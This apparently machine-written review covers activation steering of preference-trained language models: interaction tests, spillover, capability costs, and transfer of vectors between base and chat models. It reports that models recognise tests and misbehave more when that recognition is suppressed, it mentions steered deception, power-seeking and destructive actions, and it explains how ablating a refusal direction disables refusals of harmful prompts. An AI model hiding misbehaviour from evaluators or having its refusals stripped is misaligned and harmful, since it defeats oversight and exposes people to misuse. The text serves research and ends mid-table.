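# Combining activation steering with preference-trained models and with other steering vectors

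## What does it mean to stack steering on training, or one vector on another?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. An experimenter finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to some behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request, and adds a multiple of that direction as the model computes its answer. The developer has usually already trained the model to be helpful, polite and cautious, so steering acts on top of that training. A user may also want answers that are both shorter and more candid, which often takes more than one direction. The effect of either combination can't simply be inferred from the effects of its parts.

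### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. You can treat this list as a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, which is why people in this field talk about directions.

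Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than overwriting the previous layer's output. Every later layer reads from this sum, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. A vector added at a middle layer therefore reaches all the layers after it, and two vectors added at different layers end up in the same sum.

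### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict text. When given an instruction, it may continue the text as if the instruction were the opening of a document. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into a usable assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. Preference training then uses judgements of which answer is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains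 the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe in which these tasks are mathematics problems and prompts with constraints that a program can verify. The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, lists one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. The end result is a chat model, which follows instructions in a dialogue.

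### Making a steering vector and adding it

The usual recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations at one layer on examples of a behaviour (h₊) and on examples of its opposite (h₋), average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter, and they record the activation at that letter. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the two versions share, and averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise. An earlier method, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, uses a single pair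 of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) instead has the model write whole responses under opposing system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and averages the activations over all the response tokens. "Sycophancy vectors" from two papers can therefore be different directions.

Using the vector takes one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the activation the model computed, a is the coefficient, and h′ is the activation the later layers receive. A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The results depend heavily on three settings that the experimenter chooses.

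The choice of layer has the most visible effect. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering at early layers had almost no effect, while steering at layer 15 improved performance and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering. Researchers commonly steer at middle layers, partly because enough later layers remain to act on the change. They also choose different token positions. Turner and colleagues add the vector at selected positions, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt.

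Most people choose the coefficient by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose outputs score best. Too large a value degrades the text, which also limits the combined strength of several vectors added together. A coefficient of 2 may have a small effect in one paper's setup and a large effect in another's, because papers scale their vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues equalise the lengths of their vectors across behaviours before multiplying, while others scale each vector to length one and then rescale it for the layer.

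### A vector on a trained model, a vector on a vector

Steering a chat model combines two kinds of intervention. Training always comes first, permanently changing the weights before the conversation starts. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations as the model runs.

Training can also affect the outcome in two ways. It can change how the model responds to a given vector, and it can change the vector itself, because experimenters normally compute v from the model they are about to steer. To compare steering before and after training, they can use one vector on both models, which tests whether the response changed, or compute a new vector for each, which tests whether the whole procedure works better or worse. The second test alone can't separate the two effects.

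Stacking a vector on a vector is more symmetrical. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, write it as the obvious extension of the single case:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

In merged injection, the experimenter sums or averages the vectors and adds the result at one layer. The alternative is separate-layer injection, in which each vector is added at its own layer during the same run. The order of the vectors doesn't change a sum or average, but it can matter with separate layers because the later vector is added to activations that the earlier one has already altered and the layers in between have processed.

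The order of interventions can matter when models are modified in other ways. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tried 417 combinations of editing facts, compressing the model and removing hazardous knowledge. They found that the same two interventions often gave quite different results when applied in the opposite order. None of the combinations involved steering, but steering can be tested the same way, by measuring the effect of the first intervention alone, adding the second, and measuring the first one's target again.

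### The four-cell test

That comparison shows whether the second intervention damages the first. To find out whether the two together do what one would expect from each separately, an experimenter needs four measurements of the same score: with neither intervention, with A only, with B only, and with both. Medical researchers call this a factorial trial and use it to test two drugs at once. Write f(0), f(A), f(B) and f(AB) for the four scores. The interaction is

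f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(0)

which is the effect of the combination minus the sum of the two separate effects. Zero means that the effects simply add.

The four cells are easy to fill for stacked vectors. For steering on top of training, A is the training and B is the vector, so "neither" is the untrained model without steering and "B only" is the untrained model with it. "Untrained" means before the stage under study, so if the question is about post-training as a whole, the untrained model is the base model. Many papers steer only the chat model, which fills two of the four cells. That is enough to show that steering still has an effect, but not whether training made the effect larger or smaller.

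Take two interventions that each raise the score when used alone. They are complementary if the interaction is zero or positive. They are redundant if it is negative but the combination still does at least as well as the better of the two alone. They conflict if the combination does worse than the better one alone, so that adding the second intervention undoes part of the first. With invented scores out of 100:

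| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 20 | 40 | 50 | 75 | +5 |
| Redundant | 20 | 40 | 50 | 52 | −18 |
| Conflicting | 20 | 40 | 50 | 35 | −35 |

Redundancy can be partial. If the combination in the middle row had scored 65, the interaction would have been only −5, and most people would still use both.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple before-and-after effect takes about twice as many prompts per cell, assuming the cells are independent, equal in size and similarly noisy. This is because the interaction is calculated from four noisy numbers instead of two. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, note that factorial medical trials are often too small to detect interactions. A steering experiment with 50 test prompts per cell has the same problem.

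### Spillover is a different thing

A steering vector rarely changes only its target behaviour. Spillover is the effect of one vector, used alone, on a behaviour it was not meant to change. People often confuse spillover with interaction, because both appear as worse-than-expected results when two vectors are applied together.

Suppose an unsteered model scores 40 for warmth. A warmth vector alone raises the score to 60, and a brevity vector alone lowers it to 30 because short answers come across as curt. With both vectors, the score is 50. The interaction is 50 − 60 − 30 + 40 = 0, so the drop from 60 to 50 is entirely spillover from the brevity vector, which lowers warmth by ten points with or without the warmth vector. If the score with both had been 35, the interaction would have been −15, meaning that the vectors interfered with each other and lowered warmth by 15 points more than their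 separate effects predict.

Single-vector runs are enough to measure spillover, but detecting an interaction requires a run with both vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured spillover by steering three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and having another model score every output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

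Side effects between two traits need not be symmetric. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Spillover is common but usually modest, and the overlap between two vectors doesn't fully explain it. These experiments never added two vectors together, so they provide no evidence about how vectors interact when combined.

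Definitions of spillover also differ. Pan and colleagues measure it as the share of comparisons in which a judge finds that the steered answer puts more weight on a non-target value than the unsteered one does. A score of 50% means no average effect, so 49% indicates almost no spillover on average.

### Scores near their maximum

Most of these experiments measure something with an upper limit, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. If a chat model already refuses 98%, a vector that promotes refusal can add at most two points. If the same vector raises the base model's rate from 30% to 70%, the four-cell test gives an interaction of about −38 points, and the vector looks redundant with the training. Yet it may have pushed the chat model's activations just as far as the base model's, and may have made the chat model much harder to talk out of a refusal. The refusal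 rate can't reflect these changes because it is already near its maximum, a problem known as a ceiling effect. The same problem occurs near zero when a vector is supposed to reduce something. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated experiments with four cells and found that such limits could hide both the effects of the individual factors and the interaction between them.

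A milder version of this problem exists even far from the limits, because whether two effects "simply add" depends on the scale. Say a behaviour occurs in 10% of answers, in 20% with A and in 30% with B. If percentage points add, both together should give 40%. If A doubles the rate and B triples it, they should give 60%. If the effects multiply the odds, the answer is about 49%. Walter and Belo cover all three scales and point out that no interaction on one implies an interaction on another. An experimenter can use harder prompts that keep the score away from its limits, or measure the odds the model assigns to an answer instead of counting answers.

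Conflict is the most reliable of the three verdicts. If B raises the score alone but lowers it when added to A, that reversal remains under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. A finding of mild redundancy on a percentage scale is much less reliable, because a different scale could remove it.

### What "RLHF model" usually means

Papers on steering use "RLHF model", "instruction-tuned model" and "aligned model" almost interchangeably for any chat model. For example, Panickssery and colleagues compare vectors from Llama 2's base and chat versions and attribute the difference to RLHF, although the chat version also went through supervised fine-tuning. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of all post-training, so preference training may account for most of the difference or very little of it.

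To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from just before that stage and another from just after. Few developers release both. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 come with a checkpoint for each stage, but *Represented but misread* could list only the base and final versions of Gemma 3 4B. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and factual accuracy, used OLMo 3 because Qwen 3 Instruct has no public checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered OLMo 3 after each stage, which makes it one of the few experiments to separate preference training from the rest of training. That experiment covers only one model family, at 7 billion parameters.

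## Does a steering vector still work on a model that has been preference-trained?

A steering vector still works on a preference-trained model for many behaviours, within a limited range of steering strengths. Evidence dates from 2023, when Panickssery and colleagues tested their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), on Llama 2 Chat, open-weight models that Meta had trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Later experiments on newer chat models confirm the effect and show its drawbacks more clearly.

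### Seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues steered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up), corrigibility (accepting changes from developers), survival instinct, coordination with other AIs, and "myopic reward" (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later).

They tested each behaviour on 50 multiple-choice questions they hadn't used to build the vector. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour. To choose a layer, they steered at every layer in turn with coefficients of −1 and +1. On the 7B model, the effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 for all seven behaviours. On the 13B model, it usually peaked at layer 14 or 15.

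Those numbers don't carry over to other models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the search on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were 11 to 13 for Llama 2, 12 to 16 for Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 for Mistral, all roughly in the middle. For Qwen2.5 they were layers 17 to 19 of 28, about two thirds of the way through. Someone who steered Qwen2.5 at layer 13 could easily conclude that steering doesn't work on that model.

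### What a vector adds to a system prompt

The most useful table in the CAA paper applies the four-cell test to the 13B model, with system prompts in place of training. For each behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues wrote a favourable prompt that asks for the behaviour and an unfavourable one that asks for its opposite, then measured the score with and without the steering vector.

On corrigibility, for example, the vector raises the score from 0.57 to 0.83 without a system prompt, a gain of 0.26. With the favourable prompt, the vector raises it from 0.79 to 0.93, a gain of only 0.14. The interaction is −0.12, so on this scale the vector and the prompt look partly redundant.

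Measured in log-odds, the gain for corrigibility is nearly the same without the prompt (about 1.30) as with it (about 1.26). The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. This scale suits a choice between two letters because the model computes a raw score for each letter, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds. A vector that always shifts this difference by the same amount raises the probability less when it is already near 1.

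The table below gives the scores without and with the vector at a coefficient of +1. The log-odds gains follow from the published averages.

| Behaviour | No prompt | Favourable prompt | Log-odds gain, no prompt | Log-odds gain, favourable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
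| Myopic reward | 0.49 → 0.66 | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Refusal | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.55 | −0.50 |

Gains in log-odds are nearly constant for AI coordination, corrigibility and survival instinct. For myopic reward, the gain falls from 0.17 to 0.13 when measured in probability, which suggests mild redundancy, but almost doubles in log-odds.

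These are log-odds of averaged probabilities, which can differ considerably from the average of the log-odds. Suppose a test has two questions, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99, and a vector adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of each. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.996. Their average rises from 0.745 to 0.864, but the log-odds of that average rise by only 0.77. So whether the gain in the table is constant or changing, it can't establish whether the vector adds the same amount to each question's log-odds. Rounding to two decimals adds more error near 1. Scores for individual questions would be needed to find out.

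With the unfavourable prompt, the corrigibility vector raises the score only from 0.53 to 0.59, a log-odds gain of about 0.24. The survival-instinct vector still produces a log-odds gain of about 1.21 with that prompt, as much as under the other two conditions. An opposing instruction can apparently cancel most of one vector's effect without weakening another's.

Sycophancy and refusal are the exceptions. Adding the sycophancy vector lowers the sycophancy score under all three prompts, and so does subtracting it (to 0.56 without a prompt). One possible reason is that a coefficient of +1 is too large, and the score rises at smaller values but falls again by +1. The layer may also be the cause, because this table uses layer 13 and the 13B model usually responds best at 14 or 15. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

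The refusal vector works without a prompt and against the unfavourable prompt, but with the favourable prompt it lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.92. This is a conflict under the earlier definitions, but a weak one, because the table has no error bars, 50 questions is a small sample, and the score is close to its maximum.

For the other five behaviours, the favourable prompt plus the vector gives the highest score in the table. Panickssery and colleagues concede that better prompts might have achieved more on their own, leaving less for the vector to add. They also steered models after extra fine-tuning on the same behaviours, and the results were more mixed.

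### How strong can the push be?

A coefficient of +1 has no special status. Raising it strengthens the behaviour up to some point, after which the effect flattens or reverses.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports this curve for individual vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat. For the power-seeking vector, the score flattens below a coefficient of about −0.6, peaks near 0.5 and then falls. The steerable range, where a larger coefficient still increases the effect, is therefore roughly −0.6 to 0.5. The conventional coefficient of 1 is about twice the value that works best.

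A simple search over intervals containing zero finds the range. It favours intervals whose ends lie close to the lowest and highest scores on the curve, and gives some extra credit for a steep rise in between. The coefficient is then rescaled so that −1 and +1 correspond to the ends of the chosen interval. For the power-seeking vector, a rescaled coefficient of +1 equals an original coefficient of 0.5.

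Ogasawara and colleagues also object to CAA equalising vector lengths. The common length depends on the whole set of behaviours, so adding or dropping one behaviour changes how strongly the others are steered. A separate range for each vector avoids this.

The choice of range can decide whether steering appears to help at all. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ogasawara and colleagues steered towards unbiased, non-toxic and truthful answers on three standard datasets. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the better of two answers:

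| Method | BBQ (social bias) | ToxiGen (toxicity) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary addition, full range | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary addition, steerable range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting the position | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |

Ordinary addition at its default strength made the model worse on all three. Restricting the coefficient to the steerable range recovered much of the loss, but the model still did no better than without steering. The method that helped, which Ogasawara and colleagues call parameterised steering, doesn't add a fixed amount. It measures how far an activation already lies along the steering direction and moves it to a chosen point:

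h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length one, u·h is the activation's current position along it, and t is the target position. The push grows with the activation's distance from the target. Ordinary addition pushes every activation equally, so it can send one that is already near the target past it. This is a plausible explanation for the gap on a chat model, whose answers are often non-toxic to begin with, although one model and three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

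Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw the same rise and fall in written answers. They built vectors for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores generally peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, though scores for a few formatting habits improved with stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients.

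The best steering strength is therefore below the one at which the trait peaks, unless the user cares only about the trait. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for answers to a simple "You are …" prompt. If the steered averages include the extreme coefficients, they understate the quality a careful user would get.

Whether steering beat prompting also depended on the type of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misalignment behaviours such as deception and power-seeking (71.3 against 69.4). It scored far lower on public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters like the pirate (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie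 Curie. Their results fit that conclusion, but they steered at only one layer, and another might have worked better for the characters.

Their results probably belong here, but the model may not have been preference-trained. The paper calls it "Llama 3.1 8B" throughout, and Meta released both a base and a chat version under that name. The prompted answers are highly coherent, which suggests the chat version but doesn't prove it.

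More data allowed stronger steering. In Bas and Novak's example of a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. The researchers suggest that ten examples are enough to find the direction and that a hundred or more reduce the noise in it. This makes sense because a larger coefficient amplifies a vector's noise along with its signal.

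### Averages hide the questions on which steering fails

A vector that works on average can still have no effect, or the wrong one, on a particular question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) applied CAA to 36 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the effect varied between questions and was unreliable for many behaviours.

Braun found two warning signs in the examples used to build a steering vector. One is that the differences from individual pairs of examples point in many directions, so their average represents none of them well. The other is that activations for the behaviour and its opposite overlap along the steering direction, so moving along it doesn't cleanly turn one into the other. Braun concludes that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

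Bas and Novak tested a related idea and found almost no correlation between steering success and the size of the separation between positive and negative examples across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The two results are compatible if steering success depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread within them, because two groups can have distant averages and still overlap heavily. The experiments also used different behaviours and measures of success, so the disagreement may have other causes.

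### What steering costs in ability

Panickssery and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. They drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each to two options, and recorded the average probability the model assigned to the correct one. The unsteered 13B model scored 0.63. With the vectors added or subtracted at a coefficient of 1, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and the researchers concluded that steering had no significant effect.

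Guessing between two options scores 0.50, so the unsteered model, at 0.63, is only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowers the score to 0.57, which removes almost half of that margin, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers it to 0.58. Most people would want to subtract these vectors rather than add them. Adding the same two vectors left the score at 0.64, so the drop depends on the sign of the steering as well as its strength.

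For each of 56 cases (four chat models, seven behaviours and two directions), Raj looked for the coefficient between −2 and 2 that had the largest effect on the behaviour without losing too much accuracy. A coefficient qualified only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for lost accuracy stayed within a set limit on each of three multiple-choice tests, which were MMLU, ARC-Challenge for science and HellaSwag for common sense. Raj then checked the chosen coefficients, unchanged, on new questions.

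| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable coefficient at selection | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 56 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 56 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings chosen at one limit or another, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only nine stayed within the accuracy limit, and none of Llama 2's three settings did. Raj points out that the confidence intervals are wide compared with one point, so some settings may have failed through statistical noise. Raising the limit from one point to three brings a big improvement, but raising it to five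 adds little.

He also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked, and found that it wouldn't. Random vectors of equal length changed the target behaviour by almost nothing on average. The same was true of vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and of random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated answers as much as the real one did. The direction of a steering vector therefore carries information about the behaviour, even in a preference-trained model.

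Losses were larger on tests that the three-point limit did not cover. At the settings chosen under that limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because Raj used only 64 of the problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6% on average. Stronger steering almost always made prediction worse. Raj measured strength as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, which allows comparisons between models.

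Multiple-choice tests probably understate how much steering harms performance, because the model answers with a single letter. In a math solution, the vector acts on each of many tokens, and an early error can make the later steps wrong.

### From chosen letters to written answers

People mostly use chat models to write text, so a shift in the probability of "A" over "B" is only indirect evidence that steering works. Panickssery and colleagues also turned their multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and had GPT-4 rate the answers for the target behaviour. They state that steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction, but their scores for the 7B model at coefficients of −1, 0 and +1 are less uniform. Corrigibility rises from 2.30 to 2.82 to 4.70, and myopic reward from 0.20 to 1.65 to 4.38. Refusal hardly changes (4.60, 4.62, 4.62). Coordination with other AIs rises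 from 0.26 without steering to 0.58 at −1 and 0.94 at +1.

Raj tested three of the behaviours on all four of his models, with 24 prompts each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 and wasn't told which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

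The sycophancy vector works as intended in both experiments. This is odd because the sycophancy vector failed on the 13B model in CAA's multiple-choice table. The difference suggests that the multiple-choice test can miss an effect as well as exaggerate one. The refusal vector can make a model refuse less but doesn't make it refuse more. Neither experiment's average is near the top of its scale, so a simple ceiling effect doesn't explain this. A ceiling effect might still explain it if the model always declines some of the prompts and would never decline the rest.

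The two experiments disagree on hallucination. Panickssery and colleagues report a steady rise in scores (2.60, 3.28, 3.84), while Raj finds slightly more hallucination when steering in either direction. Raj's result could occur if the vector disrupts the model in general, causing more mistakes. Both experiments used a language model as judge, and Raj didn't check his judge's scores against human ratings.

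Strong steering can also prevent an answer from ending. In 12 of Raj's 288 sets of three answers (steered down, unsteered, steered up), at least one answer had not ended by 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. He removed these sets before judging, so the averages above leave out the worst failures.

### Steering a production model

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Companies can steer their own commercial models, and Anthropic has done so in safety tests before release.

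The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. During pre-release tests, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. This worried the testers, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes attempts to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and then measure its behaviour again.

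According to a summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the vectors came from two sources. Some came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a scenario as fiction and one that introduces it as real. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Steering against these directions made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the rise at 0% to 8%.

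Anthropic reports that with every attempt to suppress the model's recognition of tests, the model still did at least about as well on alignment tests as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better. It concludes that recognising tests influenced some of the model's good behaviour but that other effects of training contributed independently. Steering still worked on this fully trained commercial model, since adding vectors changed both what it said and how it acted.

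The experiment doesn't establish that 8% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Suppressing the directions may also have weakened other influences on the model's behaviour, such as ethical principles, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

The same ambiguity came up with Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. This could mean that the model would help with misuse more often in real conversations than in tests. It could also mean that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model spots a suspicious request, which it would also do in real conversations.

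Steering with a vector can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in Anthropic's tests, vectors for positive emotions increased the model's destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them.

### The missing base model

Steering only the chat model fills two cells of the four-cell test, so it doesn't show how preference training changed steerability. On corrigibility, the vector raised Llama 2 13B Chat's score from 0.57 to 0.83. Training would seem to have made the model easier to steer if the same vector raised the base model's score from 0.50 to 0.60, and harder to steer if it raised it from 0.50 to 0.95. Panickssery and colleagues didn't steer the base model, so their result is consistent with either. They did apply vectors from the 7B base model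 to its chat version, but that compares two vectors on one model.

Comparing different chat models doesn't fill the gap. Raj's four models had different post-training, and at the three-point limit the number of successful cases ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. But the models also differ in architecture and pretraining text, and any of these differences could account for the spread. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with older Claude models doesn't fill the gap either, since those models had their own post-training.

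The missing control would be easy to run for multiple-choice questions. A base model assigns probabilities to "A" and "B", as a chat model does, so an experimenter could test the same vector on both models with the same questions. Written answers are harder to compare because a base model may not answer the question at all.

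## What does preference training change in the directions that steering uses?

Post-training leaves some steering directions almost intact and changes others a lot. In the models compared so far, a truthfulness vector from the base model steers the chat model about as well as the chat model's own vector, while a refusal vector from the base model mostly fails. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing base models with finished chat models, and the few experiments that isolate preference training are small or cover only one behaviour.

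### Comparing two vectors, and swapping them

Researchers use two tests. The first is cosine similarity. They build a vector for the same behaviour from each model, v from the base model and w from the chat model, and compute

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance.

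The second test is transfer, which means adding the base model's vector v to the chat model and comparing its effect with that of the chat model's own vector w. This test is more useful to anyone who wants to reuse a vector, because a cosine doesn't show which part of the vector affects the behaviour. Suppose v and w have equal length and a cosine of 0.5. If only the part of v that lies along w affects the behaviour, v has half the effect of w. Doubling the coefficient restores the full effect, but it also doubles the part of v perpendicular to w, which may harm the text. If the behaviour instead depends on some other part that the two vectors share, v could work as well as w.

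### Llama 2 changes least in its middle layers

Panickssery and colleagues ran both tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The similarity between base and chat vectors falls with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Vectors from the base model also steer the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. The researchers infer that RLHF has less effect on how the model represents information in those layers.

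The similarity peak is better evidence for that inference than the transfer result. This chat model's own vectors also steer it best around layer 13, so a base vector would probably work best there even if training had changed every layer equally. Dividing the base vector's effect at each layer by the chat vector's effect at the same layer would separate the two explanations, but that ratio is hard to recover because the results are charted without numerical values.

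### The truthfulness direction survives

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured transfer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. For truthfulness, they had models label short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as TRUE or FALSE. The steering vector is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. They built it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth set about a different subject.

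They measured how far steering moved the difference between the probability of TRUE and the probability of FALSE, as a share of the distance to the opposite extreme. If a false statement starts at −0.8 and steering moves it to +0.64, it has covered 1.44 of a possible 1.8, which gives a score of 0.8. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Subject of the statements | Base vector on base model | Base vector on chat model | Chat vector on chat model |
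|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Spanish–English translation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The two right-hand columns differ by at most 0.04, and the base vector does slightly better on five of the six subjects. For Mistral 7B, the chat model averages 0.74 with the base vector and 0.73 with its own. Cosine similarities between the Llama vectors are also high.

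The first two number columns show results for the same vector on the base and chat models, a control missing from most steering papers. The average rises from 0.74 on the base model to 0.78 on the chat model, and on Mistral from 0.66 to 0.74. For this behaviour, post-training didn't make the models harder to steer. However, the test used one-word verdicts on simple statements, and a vector that flips TRUE to FALSE may do little for honesty in a long answer.

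Du and colleagues also copied whole activations from one model to another while the models processed these statements. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model can't use.

### The refusal direction mostly doesn't transfer

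A single direction, known as the refusal direction, largely governs whether a chat model declines a request. Du and colleagues built it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests. To stop a model refusing harmful ones, they removed the activation's component along the direction at every layer:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. They then counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", using 100 prompts of each kind. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

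| Steered model | Change | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Added, harmless prompts | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| | Removed, harmful prompts | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 SFT | Added, harmless prompts | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| | Removed, harmful prompts | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Added, harmless prompts | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| | Removed, harmful prompts | 98 | 0 | 87 |
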